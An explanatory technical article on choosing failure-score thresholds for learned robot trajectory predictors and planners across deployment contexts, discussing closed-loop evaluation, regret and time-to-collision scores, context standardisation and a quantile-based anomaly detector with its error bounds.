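# Setting Failure Thresholds for Learned Robot Planners and Predictors Across Different Deployment Contexts

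## When does a wrong prediction count as a robot failure?

A robot that moves among people has to act before it knows what they will do. A self-driving car starts to pull into a gap in traffic while the driver behind can still close it. A delivery robot at a doorway has to go or wait before the person coming the other way has shown which they prefer to do. Most such robots therefore use a predictor, a model trained on recordings of traffic or pedestrians to forecast where everyone nearby will be over the next few seconds. A planner uses those forecasts to choose the robot's actions.

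Predictors are often wrong, often without consequ ​ences. People who run or improve these robots want to find the runs in which a wrong prediction did have consequences. They usually compute a score for each run and count runs above a threshold as failures. It is hard to choose that threshold and to know whether it still makes sense in another city, on another task or with another kind of planner.

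### The loop

Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, write the arrangement down in two expressions. The predictor is a conditional distribution

$$P_\theta(a^H \mid a^R, s, C)$$

over the future actions $a^H$ of all the people in the scene. It depends on a candidate sequence of robot actions $a^R$, the current state $s$ of everyone involved (positions, headings, speeds) and the context $C$, such as the map. The planner is a function that returns a robot plan:

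$$a^R = \pi_\phi(s, P_\theta, C)$$

The subscripts $\theta$ and $\phi$ stand for the parameters of the two parts. The robot carries out the beginning of its plan, the people around it respond, its sensors measure the new state, and both parts run again. A forecast therefore changes the robot's action, which changes the human behavior that the next forecast has to predict correctly.

Planners can be reward-based or generative. A reward-based planner scores candidate plans with an explicit reward function and takes the best one. In the driving experiments of Nakamura and colleagues, the reward is a hand-tuned sum of terms for progress along the lane, lane-keeping, collisions and control effort. A generative planner has no such function and instead samples actions from a distribution learned from demonstrations. In the standard cycle described in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative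 Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025), the model samples a short sequence of actions, the robot executes the first few, and the model samples again. Two samples from the same observation can differ greatly and both be fine, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. Some generative planners also combine prediction and planning, with one network producing the person's path and the robot's path together.

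With a reward function, evaluators can score a failure by calculating how much the mistake reduced the reward. They can't do this with a generative planner because it doesn't provide a reward.

### Harmless mistakes and harmful ones

Nakamura and colleagues describe three driving scenes in which a robot car's predictor is wrong. In the first, it predicts that parked cars will turn into the road. They stay parked, and the robot car drives past, as it should have anyway. In the second, it predicts that a stranded truck will pull away, but the truck stays put and the robot car hits it. In the third, it predicts that nearby cars will change lanes. They don't, and the robot car loses time unnecessarily.

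All three are component-level failures because the forecast was wrong, whatever the robot then did. Only the truck and lane-change scenes are also system-level failures, because there the wrong forecast made the robot's behaviour worse. The broader argument that learned parts should be judged by the competence of the whole robot goes back at least to *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022). In the same year, *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to trajectory prediction, with a monitor meant to react only to "harmful" errors.

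Cases similar to the stranded truck have occurred on real streets. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) concerns a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle through Phoenix in December 2023. The company's robotaxi software could mispredict the motion of a vehicle in that position, and two Waymo cars struck the pickup several minutes apart. Nobody was hurt, and the recall covered 444 vehicles. In March 2023, a Cruise robotaxi collided with an articulated bus in San Francisco. According to the recall report at NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the rear section of such a bus could hide the front section, and the software could then infer that both were still moving forward while the bus was slowing down.

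A wrong prediction can cause a delay as well as a collision, though the delay is less visible. *AToM* (2025) studies how to predict people who adapt to a robot over repeated encounters. In its doorway simulations, one baseline predictor left the robot waiting even when the person meant to let it through. In a different scenario, the same predictor led the robot into a collision.

The claim that a wrong prediction "made the behaviour worse" is counterfactual, because it compares what the robot did with what it would have done had it known how people were going to move. A crash alone therefore does not establish a system-level prediction failure, since a planner can crash even with perfect forecasts. The same wrong forecast can also be harmful with one planner and harmless with another. Measurements support both points.

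### Accuracy on recordings and driving in the loop

Open-loop evaluation tests a predictor against recorded logs. The predictor receives the first second or so of a scene and forecasts the rest. The usual score is average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance in metres between the forecast and recorded positions over the forecast period. A common variant, minADE, lets the predictor offer several paths, often six, and scores only the one closest to the recording. Closed-loop evaluation has the predictor and planner control a robot, usually in simulation, so the robot's actions change what happens next.

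Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, tested how well prediction accuracy carries over to driving performance. They trained three well-known predictors, MTR, Wayformer and AutoBot, and a smaller version of each. They added a kinematic predictor, which extrapolates current motion and ignores the road, and an oracle, which replays the actual movements of other road users. They then paired each predictor with two planners in nuPlan, a simulator built on more than 1,300 hours of real driving. The single-forecast planner uses only the most probable path for each road user, while the contingency planner prepares for several possible paths and delays committing to one. The researchers tested each pairing on 50 scenes of 15 seconds, chosen because the car had to interact with another road user. nuPlan scores each scene from 0 to 1 and gives a 0 for any at-fault collision.

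| Predictor | Parameters (millions) | Open-loop minADE (m) | Single-forecast planner: score (collisions) | Contingency planner: score (collisions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | – | 0 | 0.746 (12%) | 0.881 (2%) |
| Wayformer | 15.2 | 0.50 | 0.654 (14%) | 0.837 (6%) |
| Wayformer-Mini | 3.9 | 0.53 | 0.693 (10%) | 0.836 (4%) |
| MTR | 65.2 | 0.60 | 0.697 (12%) | 0.818 (8%) |
| AutoBot | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.585 (14%) | 0.790 (8%) |
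| MTR-Mini | 9.3 | 0.64 | 0.697 (16%) | 0.850 (2%) |
| AutoBot-Mini | 0.74 | 1.20 | 0.580 (14%) | 0.805 (4%) |
| Kinematic | – | 3.89 or 2.23 | 0.697 (18%) | 0.748 (4%) |

(The two kinematic errors belong to a constant-velocity version and a version with six hypotheses.)

MTR-Mini, which has 86% fewer parameters than MTR, ranked fifth among the learned predictors on open-loop error but first in closed-loop driving with the contingency planner. AutoBot-Mini had twice the error of AutoBot but scored slightly higher with that planner. With the single-forecast planner, plain extrapolation tied with MTR for the best score apart from the oracle's, though extrapolation also had the most collisions. Accuracy did matter to some extent, since the kinematic predictor was clearly the worst with the contingency planner. But once forecasts were tolerably good, reducing their error further did not visibly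 improve the driving.

AutoBot's most probable forecast kept changing from one moment to the next, so the single-forecast planner kept changing course. This instability is probably why AutoBot did poorly with that planner, and an error averaged over single forecasts does not measure it.

With perfect forecasts (the oracle row), the single-forecast planner still had at-fault collisions in six of 50 scenes (12%). Prediction error contributed to none of these collisions, so a monitor that attributed every crash to the predictor would be wrong about all six.

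With only fifty scenes, though, the difference between 2% and 8% collisions is three scenes, and three zeroed scores are enough to account for MTR-Mini's lead over MTR. The exact ranking is therefore weak evidence, and the lack of a close link between prediction error and driving performance is the more reliable result. The test was also only partly closed-loop. The robot's choices changed its own position and later plans, but other road users replayed their recorded paths whatever it did. Bouzidi and colleagues set it up this way to keep the comparison between predictors clean.

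Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, had already tested predictors in traffic that reacts. They ran eight predictors with two planners and measured each predictor's ADE both on a fixed dataset from the simulator and during interactive driving. ADE correlated strongly with driving performance when measured during interactive driving, but had no significant correlation when measured on the fixed dataset. They estimated that the difference between the two settings, which they call the dynamics gap, explained 77.0% of the mismatch between prediction error and driving performance for the simpler planner and 70.3% for the more elaborate one. Prediction speed also mattered. When the elaborate planner had to keep up with real time, a constant-velocity predictor that ran in one millisecond led to better driving than neural networks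 that needed 10 to 24 milliseconds.

Later studies support the same conclusion. *Measuring What Matters* (Da, Isele and colleagues, 2026) tested 9,059 recorded scenarios and found that larger displacement errors were associated with slightly better driving (correlations of about 0.34 to 0.40, depending on the predictor). *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined whole planners and reported a rank correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and closed-loop score. Recalculating from the seven rows in its table gives a figure closer to −0.14, and neither correlation is statistically significant.

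Logs can still provide a good deal of information about driving if the score measures how well the robot drives. Wang and colleagues also found a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight planners when the open-loop score counted collisions, leaving the road and progress instead of error in metres. For driving systems built on vision-language models, *DriveHierarchy* (2026) gives correlations between 0.42 and 0.66, depending on which open-loop ability is measured. Replay cannot show anything that depends on the robot having acted differently. In *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of highway work zones, two planners have almost equal closed-loop scores, but one gets further by driving aggressively while the other commits fewer infractions. That trade-off disappears on replayed logs because the recording fixes how far the car gets.

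### Scores, thresholds and the errors they make

A rollout is one complete run of the robot, from the start of a task or scenario to its end. A failure score is a number $S$ that someone computes from a rollout and that is meant to be higher when something went wrong. A threshold $\gamma$ turns the score into a decision: flag the rollout if $S > \gamma$. Some scores need hindsight and serve to sort logs after the fact, while others run live and can stop the robot. Either way the monitor can err in two directions:

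$$\text{false-alarm rate} = P(S > \gamma \mid \text{acceptable}), \qquad \text{miss rate} = P(S \le \gamma \mid \text{failed})$$

Suppose four acceptable rollouts score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and two failed ones score 0.4 and 0.7. A threshold of 0.5 flags one acceptable rollout out of four (a false-alarm rate of 25%) and misses one failure out of two (a miss rate of 50%). Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches both failures at the same false-alarm rate. With real data the scores overlap more, so lowering the miss rate usually raises the false-alarm rate.

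The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable rollouts that the monitor flags, so most alarms can be false even when the rate is low. If 10 rollouts in 1,000 fail and the false-alarm rate is 5%, the monitor flags about 50 acceptable rollouts and at most 10 failed ones.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) lets researchers compare scores without choosing a threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen failed rollout scores above a randomly chosen acceptable one, with ties counting half. A score no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect score has an AUROC of 1. In the toy example, the failed rollout scores higher in seven of the eight failed-acceptable pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875.

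Doubling every score leaves the AUROC at 0.875 because the order does not change, but the old threshold of 0.5 now flags half of the acceptable rollouts instead of a quarter. A high AUROC shows that a good threshold may exist in the setting where someone measured it, but not what that threshold is or whether it will work in a different setting.

### Three things people mean by "calibrated"

The word "calibrate" causes a lot of confusion here because it has three meanings. When Nakamura and colleagues write that their score calibrates failure detection, they mean that scores are comparable across situations, so a 0.4 at an intersection should be about as bad as a 0.4 behind a stopped truck. When Römer and colleagues calibrate a monitor, they set its threshold from the scores of earlier successful rollouts so that the false-alarm rate stays below a level chosen in advance, a procedure called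 conformal calibration. Weather forecasters mean that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast.

These properties can occur separately. An engineer can tune a threshold to hold false alarms to 5% in one warehouse, but the scores may mean something quite different in the next. Scores can also be comparable everywhere even if nobody has worked out what error rate a given cut-off produces. Carrying a threshold from one deployment context to another mostly requires comparable scores and stated error rates. A score can be useful without also matching frequencies.

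A generalized regret score between 0 and 1 is easily mistaken for a probability of failure. The score is the gap between the probability, in hindsight, of the robot's most likely action and the probability of the action it took. Nakamura and colleagues' project page shows three encounters between a small wheeled robot and a pedestrian. The encounter with an accurate forecast scored 0.078, and the one with a wrong but irrelevant forecast scored 0.053. The third, in which a wrong forecast ended in a collision, scored 0.307. This doesn't mean a 31% chance of failure, since the robot had already hit the person. Anyone who read the score as a probability and set the threshold at 0.5 would have classed the collision as acceptable.

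## Why does one fixed threshold fail in different settings?

A threshold carries over to a new deployment context only if acceptable rollouts get roughly the same scores there as before. But the usual failure scores (prediction error in metres, time to collision, lost reward and the likelihood of the observed motion) all shift with speed, traffic or local habits, even when the robot is behaving well.

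### Error in metres

Suppose a predictor misjudges every agent's speed by 10%. After $t$ seconds, its forecast for an agent moving at speed $v$ is off by $0.1vt$, which averages $0.2v$ over a four-second forecast. The average error is 0.28 m for a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s and 6 m for a car moving at 30 m/s. A 1 m threshold on average error would flag only the car, although the relative error is the same and may not have mattered to the robot in either case.

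ADE also depends on the other agents in the scene. The simulated driving scenes that Nakamura and colleagues selected by ADE tended to contain many agents, or one agent whose motion was badly mispredicted. In one scene, most of the error came from repeated predictions that a faraway vehicle would change lanes. Averaging can also hide an important mistake. A 3 m error on the one car in the robot's path adds 1 m to the average in a scene with three vehicles, but only 0.1 m in a scene with thirty.

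Their predictor had an ADE of 0.371 on nuScenes, the recorded driving data they had trained it on. In the simulator, its ADE was 0.610 on low-regret (mostly harmless) scenes and 0.639 on high-regret (harmful) ones. Moving from recordings to simulation therefore raised the error by 0.24, much more than the 0.03 difference between low-regret and high-regret scenes, though the 0.03 is very rough because it is based on only three high-regret scenes. A threshold of 0.5, which looks sensible on the recordings, is below the average error on even the low-regret simulated scenes.

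In the master's thesis *Mode Collapse Happens*, Hugenholtz (2024) argues that distance errors can't be compared across datasets because they depend so heavily on a dataset's density and number of agents. He looks instead at whether two vehicles whose paths cross rotate clockwise or anticlockwise around each other, which reveals who goes first. Earlier versions of this method also had a "static" class for pairs whose angle of rotation stayed below a fixed cut-off. That angle also varies between settings, because it depends on speed, road layout and the length of the forecast, so he set the cut-off to zero.

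A different remedy is to keep the error in metres but give more weight to the agents that matter. Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, start from a planning cost $c$, a weighted sum of terms for things like staying in lane and keeping clear of others. They fit its weights to recorded driving, then calculate how strongly the cost responds to a small change in each agent's forecast. For a set of agents $A$, the weighted error is

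$$\text{PI-ADE} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} f(g_a)\,\text{ADE}_a, \qquad g_a = \left|\nabla_{\hat{s}_a} c\right|$$

where $\hat{s}_a$ is the forecast for agent $a$ and $f$ turns its sensitivity $g_a$ into a weight. In a head-on encounter, they compared two forecasts with the same ADE of 0.075. The one that veered into the robot's path had a sensitivity of 0.90, and the one that veered away had 0.21. They report a weighted error 25% higher for the first (their published sensitivities, put through their weighting rule, give 33%). On real driving data, the nearest agents were often irrelevant, such as pedestrians on the pavement, so distance is a poor substitute for this calculation.

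Ivanovic and Pavone also applied the idea to a threshold. An object detector gets credit for finding a car only if it places the car within a set distance of its true position. They divided that distance by one plus the sensitivity, so the detector has to be more precise about cars that could change the robot's plan.

This helps with relevance more than with scale. The errors are still in metres, and the sensitivities depend on the fitted cost function. The weight for keeping away from another agent's current position was 0.37 in the toy simulation and 11.9 on nuScenes, so there's no reason to think a sensitivity of 0.9 means the same in both. One variant divides each sensitivity by the scene's total, which removes the cost function's scale but leaves the errors in metres.

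Da and colleagues vary the score with the scene. A classifier estimates the probability that a scene is critical, and as that probability rises, the emphasis shifts from accuracy (on a quiet highway) to the spread of the forecasts (at a busy intersection). But spread is measured as an area and error as a distance, so the balance between them still depends on how large each is in a given place.

### Time to collision

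Time to collision (TTC) is the gap between two road users divided by their closing speed, or the time until they would touch if neither changed course. The braking needed to avoid contact is

$$\frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2\,\Delta s} = \frac{\Delta v}{2\,\text{TTC}}$$

where $\Delta s$ is the gap and $\Delta v$ the closing speed. At a TTC of 3 s, a car closing at 2 m/s has to slow by 0.33 m/s², which passengers would hardly notice. A car closing at 25 m/s has to brake at 4.2 m/s², well into emergency braking.

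The right threshold also depends on the type of encounter. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) points out that a TTC of 3 s can be dangerous between fast cars on a highway but normal when one driver is letting another change lanes, or when cars are slowing for an urban intersection. A related measure for crossing paths is post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving the crossing point and the other arriving. A post-encroachment time of 2 s is risky for cars but common among cyclists.

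Time to collision (TTC) can also fail to reflect danger. Two cars travelling in parallel in neighbouring lanes, half a metre apart, have an infinite TTC.

### Lost reward

Canonical regret compares rewards, and a reward has no natural unit. Designers typically tune the weights until the robot behaves sensibly, but sensible behaviour doesn't pin down the scale. Suppose the reward $R$ in context $C$ became

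$$R' = k(C)\,R + b(C), \qquad k(C) > 0$$

The planner would choose the same plans, because the highest-scoring plan would still score highest, but every regret in that context would be $k(C)$ times as large. So a regret of 10 can mean different things in a car park and on a motorway, even if the robot drives well in both.

Designers don't usually set a different $k$ for each place, but the reward terms can have a similar effect. A penalty summed over nearby vehicles grows with traffic, and a squared distance to the goal grows quickly on long roads. When Ivanovic and Pavone fitted their cost to nuScenes, the goal term got a weight of 0.000003, which they attributed to the size of those squared distances. In an example from Nakamura and colleagues, two quite unequal mistakes, a crash into a truck and a swerve at an intersection, lost almost the same reward.

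### Likelihood of the observed motion

Another option is to ask how probable the observed motion was under a model of normal behaviour, and to flag the improbable. The usual score is the negative log-likelihood. For a single coordinate $x$ with a normal distribution, it is

$$-\ln p(x) = \ln \sigma + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\pi + \frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The last term measures how far the person strayed from the expected position $\mu$. The first depends only on $\sigma$, which is how much people's movements normally vary. If $\sigma$ is 0.2 m in a corridor and 2 m in a plaza, someone who strays by 0.4 m (two standard deviations) in the corridor scores 1.31, while someone who walks *exactly* where the model expected in the plaza scores 1.61. Any threshold low enough to catch the person in the corridor therefore flags everyone in the plaza.

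Another problem, which no rescaling fixes, is that an unusual arrangement of vehicles can be safe and an everyday one hazardous, as Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*.

### Longer rollouts

Many monitors calculate a score at every time step and keep the highest. If each step of an acceptable rollout has probability $p$ of exceeding the threshold, and the steps are independent, then a rollout of $T$ steps sets off a false alarm with probability

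$$1 - (1-p)^T$$

With $p = 0.001$ and ten steps a second, that is 18% for a 20-second rollout and 70% for a two-minute one. Time steps in real rollouts are strongly correlated, so the true increase is slower, but extending a rollout cannot lower its maximum.

Summed scores have the same problem. Nakamura and colleagues add up regret over the time steps of a scene, which is harmless in their driving experiment because every scene lasts 20 seconds. Dividing by duration would make scenes of different lengths more comparable, but a brief, serious failure would then count for less in a long, uneventful run.

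### Two contexts, worked through

These numbers are invented for illustration. In context A, scores are distributed as Normal(1, 0.3) for acceptable rollouts and Normal(2, 0.3) for harmful ones, where the second number is the standard deviation. In context B, the distributions are Normal(3, 0.6) and Normal(5, 0.6). The score separates acceptable from harmful rollouts equally well in both contexts, but a typical acceptable rollout in B scores higher than nearly every harmful one in A.

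| Score | Threshold | A: false alarms | A: misses | B: false alarms | B: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 1.5 | 5% | 5% | 99% | 0% |
| Raw | 4 | 0% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Standard deviations above the context's acceptable mean | 1.67 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

No single threshold between 1.5 and 4 works well for the raw score in both contexts. With equal numbers of all four kinds of rollout, even the best one misclassifies about 27% of them. Pooling the two contexts also lowers the AUROC from 0.99 to 0.76, so an evaluator who looked only at the pooled figure might conclude that the score is poor when the drop comes from mixing the contexts.

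The last row of the table uses

$$z = \frac{S - \mu_C}{\sigma_C}$$

where $\mu_C$ and $\sigma_C$ are the mean and standard deviation of acceptable scores in context $C$. Acceptable rollouts then have the distribution Normal(0, 1) in both contexts, and harmful ones have Normal(3.33, 1).

Standardising by context works only if the monitor can identify the current context. If it standardises a rollout from B with the figures for A, the threshold of 1.67 is equivalent to the raw threshold of 1.5, and 99% of acceptable runs in B set it off. The method also needs enough observed acceptable runs from each context to estimate the mean and spread, and these aren't available on a robot's first day in a new setting.

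The miss rates are equal partly because I chose idealised numbers that put the mean of harmful runs 3.33 standard deviations above the mean of acceptable runs in both contexts. If harmful runs in B were Normal(4, 0.6) instead, the false-alarm rate would stay at 5% but the monitor would miss half the failures, and this could not be detected from acceptable runs alone.

Subtracting the local mean can also hide real danger. If acceptable scores are higher in B because B is a badly designed junction where everyone drives too close together, the subtraction makes that closeness look normal.

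### Conflict thresholds on real roads

Road-safety researchers have struggled with this problem for decades. Because crashes are too rare to study easily, researchers count traffic conflicts, or near misses, usually by flagging encounters whose time to collision (TTC) drops below a cut-off. The standard cut-off is 1.5 s, which *PRISA* (2026) uses in its study of intersections monitored by roadside lidar. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) finds no consensus on which values between 1.0 and 2.5 s signal danger, and notes that many encounters below 1.5 s end safely. The correlation between conflict counts and crash counts also changes with the context and the threshold. A review, *Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023), warns that using one threshold in different traffic conditions can easily under- or overestimate safety, and recommends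 choosing it by conflict type and traffic. A common cut-off for required braking is 3.4 m/s², but the appropriate value depends on the vehicle's brakes and the road surface.

Jiao and colleagues replace the separate cut-offs with a distribution that varies continuously with the situation. Their model takes in the speeds, headings and lengths of two vehicles, among other things, and estimates the distribution of gaps that drivers normally keep in that situation. Let $F(s \mid \theta)$ be the probability of a gap smaller than $s$ in situation $\theta$. The probability that $n$ such encounters all have wider gaps is $(1-F)^n$, and the method calls an encounter a conflict of intensity $n$ if

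$$\left(1 - F(s \mid \theta)\right)^n > 0.5$$

A threshold of $n = 17$ therefore flags gaps among the tightest 4% for the situation, whatever that is in metres.

The model was trained on lane changes filmed by drones over German highways and tested on 66 near-crashes from a US study of the early 2000s. A warning counted as correct if it came in the three seconds before the vehicles were closest, and as false if it came in the first three seconds of the event. At $n = 17$, the model caught 63 of the 66 near-crashes and gave three false warnings. Time-to-collision (TTC) caught 62 and gave no false warnings with a threshold of 4.2 s, nearly three times the standard 1.5 s.

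The learned distribution transferred to another country and another decade, but it did not beat TTC there. All but two of the near-crashes involved a vehicle directly ahead or behind, where TTC works best. Jiao and colleagues also chose every threshold on the same 66 events they scored, so the test does not show that a threshold would transfer.

They then applied both thresholds to 13,364 German lane changes. Of the 750 conflicts flagged, both methods found 67, TTC alone found 18 and the new method alone found 665. Nobody had labelled these encounters as dangerous or safe, so we can't tell how many of the 665 were dangers that TTC missed. Some may well have been, because the two-dimensional TTC used here catches vehicles closing in from the side but ignores vehicles that are very close without being on course to touch. But if the fitted distribution is right, about 4% of ordinary moments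 also fall below the cut-off by construction.

*Learning Collision Risk from Naturalistic Driving with Generalised Surrogate Safety Measures* describes a successor to this approach, the generalised surrogate safety measure (GSSM), which uses neural networks to learn the normal spacing and still needs no crash labels. Li and colleagues, who were proposing a rival method, tested GSSM on reconstructed events from the same US study. When each method had to catch at least 90% of dangerous events, 97.16% of GSSM's warnings were correct, against 65.41% for a two-dimensional version of TTC. When the requirement was 80%, the two performed about equally (98.88% for GSSM and 99.33% for TTC). Two hand-designed physical measures matched GSSM at the 90% requirement, with 98.09% and 97.26%. Comparing a gap with what is normal for the situation therefore seems to improve on TTC when more dangerous events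 must be caught, but not obviously on every hand-designed measure.

Other researchers use crashes as the reference. They use extreme value theory, the statistics of rare maxima and minima, to fit the tail of a conflict measure and extend it to the point of collision. This gives an estimated crash risk instead of a count of near misses. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes a study by Anis and colleagues that did this with TTC measured by automated vehicles on road networks in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. In principle, a crash probability means the same thing in every setting. But estimating it requires extrapolating well beyond most of the data, and it covers only collisions, so it misses other failures, such as a robot waiting at a doorway for no reason.

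### Compared with what?

Jiao and colleagues compare a gap with the gaps that other drivers keep. A robot's engineers can make more kinds of comparison because they also have its predictor, planner and logs. They can compare what happened with what the predictor forecast, the action taken with the actions the planner would have favoured in hindsight, or a whole rollout with earlier acceptable ones. The same run can look ordinary in one of these comparisons and terrible in another, so engineers have to choose a reference distribution for the score before they pick a threshold.

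## Can the predictor's own forecasts set the threshold?

The robot's own predictor can supply a reference distribution. At each planning step, it samples many possible futures for the next few seconds, and a reward-based planner calculates how good or bad each would be for the robot. Farid and colleagues use those results to set the threshold. Their detector raises an alarm when the actual outcome is worse for the robot than in nearly all of the sampled futures.

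### Ranking the outcome

The detector uses a planning cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed, so higher is worse. It works in four steps:

1. The predictor samples $M$ future paths for each nearby road user.
2. The planner's cost function gives each sample a cost at each future time step. Sorted from low to high, the costs for one step are $\hat c^{\,1} \le \dots \le \hat c^{\,M}$.
3. When that time step arrives, the robot calculates the same cost, $c^\star$, from where the road users actually are.
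4. The detector raises an alarm, and identifies the road user involved, if $c^\star \ge \hat c^{\,M-n}$.

An alarm therefore means that the actual cost was at least as high as $M-n$ of the samples. With $n = 1$, the detector raises no alarm if two or more sampled futures were worse than what happened. The planner needs the samples and their costs anyway, so the extra computation takes less than 0.1 milliseconds.

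The detector is meant to catch *p*-quantile anomalies, in which the actual cost falls in the top fraction $p$ of the predictor's full distribution of costs. The robot can't calculate that distribution exactly because the cost function is nonlinear, so it uses samples to estimate where the actual cost falls.

In an invented example with ten samples and $n = 1$, the cut-off is the ninth-lowest cost. On a quiet road, the sampled costs are 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 6, so the cut-off is 5. At a busy junction, they are 20, 22, 25, 25, 28, 30, 33, 35, 40 and 55, so the cut-off is 40. An actual cost of 12 sets off an alarm on the road but not at the junction, and nobody had to choose a cost value for either place. Multiplying every cost in one context by a positive constant, or adding a constant, doesn't change which outcomes set off an alarm, because the ranks stay the same. This removes the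 problem that made lost reward hard to compare between contexts.

Ranks discard information too. A cost slightly above every sample gets the same rank as a crash.

The comparison also limits which failures the detector can find. If a car turns away from the robot when the predictor expected it to go straight, the cost falls and the detector correctly raises no alarm. It also raises no alarm when the predictor correctly predicts a dangerous manoeuvre, so it is no substitute for a collision warning. The detector also misses needless caution. A robot that slows down for lane changes that never come loses time because of a wrong forecast, but the actual cost is no higher than the predicted costs because they all include the delay from the slow plan.

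### What the theorem bounds

With only $M$ samples, the detector can misjudge where the actual cost falls in the predictor's distribution. Farid and colleagues prove a limit on how often this happens. Let $c_p$ be the cost that separates the top share $p$ from the rest. Each sample has probability $p$ of landing above $c_p$, so the number that do, $K$, has a Binomial$(M, p)$ distribution. Flagging a cost below $c_p$ requires at most $n$ samples above $c_p$, and failing to flag a cost above it requires at least $n+1$. So

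$$\text{FPR} \le P(K \le n) = \sum_{i=0}^{n} \binom{M}{i} p^i (1-p)^{M-i}, \qquad \text{FNR} \le P(K \ge n+1) = 1 - P(K \le n)$$

where FPR and FNR are the theorem's false-positive and false-negative rates. The two bounds always sum to 1. With $M = 100$, $p = 0.05$ and $n = 1$, the false-positive bound is $0.95^{100} + 100 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{99} \approx 0.037$, which leaves 0.963 for the false-negative bound.

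| $n$ | Alarm if the actual cost is at least as high as | False-positive bound | False-negative bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 of 100 samples | 0.037 | 0.963 |
| 5 | 95 of 100 samples | 0.616 | 0.384 |
| 9 | 91 of 100 samples | 0.972 | 0.028 |

Both bounds, including the false-negative bound of 0.963, describe the worst case, in which the actual cost is right at $c_p$. The detector classifies costs further from $c_p$ much more reliably. With $n = 1$, a cost at the 90th percentile of the predictor's distribution has about a 0.03% chance of triggering an alarm, and a cost at the 99.9th percentile has about a 0.5% chance of not triggering one. The detector can therefore have few errors of both kinds, even though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

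These errors concern a cost's percentile, not whether harm occurred. A "false positive" here is a cost that the detector places in the predictor's top 5% when it belongs outside. The theorem would hold even if the predictor's forecasts were useless.

The false-positive bound also doesn't give the probability that an alarm is correct. It holds for a given actual cost, over the random choice of samples. If every actual cost were just below $c_p$, the detector would rarely raise an alarm, and every alarm would be wrong. Farid and colleagues nevertheless interpret the bound as guaranteeing that, after an alarm, the cost is in the top share with probability at least one minus the bound.

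Finally, the theorem covers a single comparison, while the detector makes one for every road user at every time step. If the predicted costs are exactly right, the actual cost behaves like one more sample. With $M = 100$ and $n = 1$, it then sets off an alarm 2 times in 101. Ten road users and four time steps make 40 comparisons. If these were independent, the chance of at least one alarm would be 55%. The paper suggests, as future work, requiring several anomalies before an alarm.

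### Tests on nuPlan and nuScenes

For their main test, Farid and colleagues ran a planner in 260 nuPlan scenarios with other vehicles that react to the robot car. The predictor was Trajectron++, a neural network that forecasts each road user's path from its recent motion and that of its neighbours. The planner chose among 3,375 manoeuvres for the next two seconds by scoring each on seven criteria, such as time to collision, distance to others and comfort.

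The runs contained 2,568 prediction horizons (periods covered by one forecast). The researchers labelled each by eye from plots of the predicted and actual paths, without using the planning costs. They marked about 90 (3.5%) as harmful prediction errors. In one example, the predictor forecast that other road users would slow down or stop before reaching the car, but they came very close to it.

The table compares the detector with five others. The "best" thresholds are the ones that did best on the test data, and the "preset" ones use no labelled data. Each pair of figures gives false alarms, then misses.

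| Detector | What sets off an alarm | AUROC | Best threshold | Preset threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p*-quantile detector | Actual cost ranks high among predicted costs | 0.946 | 8.4%, 7.9% | 3.4%, 28.8% or 4.2%, 13.9% |
| Partial degradation test | Actual costs exceed predicted ones over some time steps | 0.932 | 18.5%, 5.8% | 3.7%, 26.3% |
| Uniform degradation test | A weighted mean of actual costs exceeds the predicted one | 0.912 | 10.6%, 11.5% | 3.5%, 29.9% |
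| Time to collision | Time to collision is short | 0.864 | 17.3%, 13.7% | – |
| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | A collision is possible if others behave as badly as they can | 0.862 | 23.7%, 7.2% | 11.8%, 48.6% |
| Likelihood | Observed motion was improbable under the forecast | 0.693 | 45.9%, 24.5% | – |

The top three methods all compare actual costs with predicted costs. The likelihood detector uses the same forecasts but doesn't convert them into costs, and it does far worse. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from comparing costs rather than motions, and ranking raises AUROC by only 0.014 over the partial degradation test.

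Harmful errors were so rare that most alarms were still false. At its best threshold, the *p*-quantile detector caught about 83 of the 90 harmful horizons but also flagged roughly 208 acceptable ones.

For the preset thresholds, Farid and colleagues defined an anomaly as a cost in the top 5% and used the theorem to choose $M$ and $n$. The version that kept the false-positive bound below 5% missed 28.8% of the harmful horizons, and the version that kept the false-negative bound below 5% still missed 13.9%. This is consistent with the theorem, because the people labelling the data had a broader idea of harm than the top 5% of predicted costs. The best threshold corresponded to roughly the top 35%.

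The version with the false-positive bound had a false-alarm rate of 3.4%, which the paper counts as satisfying its 5% bound. But the theorem doesn't cover hand-labelled errors, so this agreement proves little. The other version had a measured false-alarm rate of 4.2%, although its theoretical false-positive bound was above 95%.

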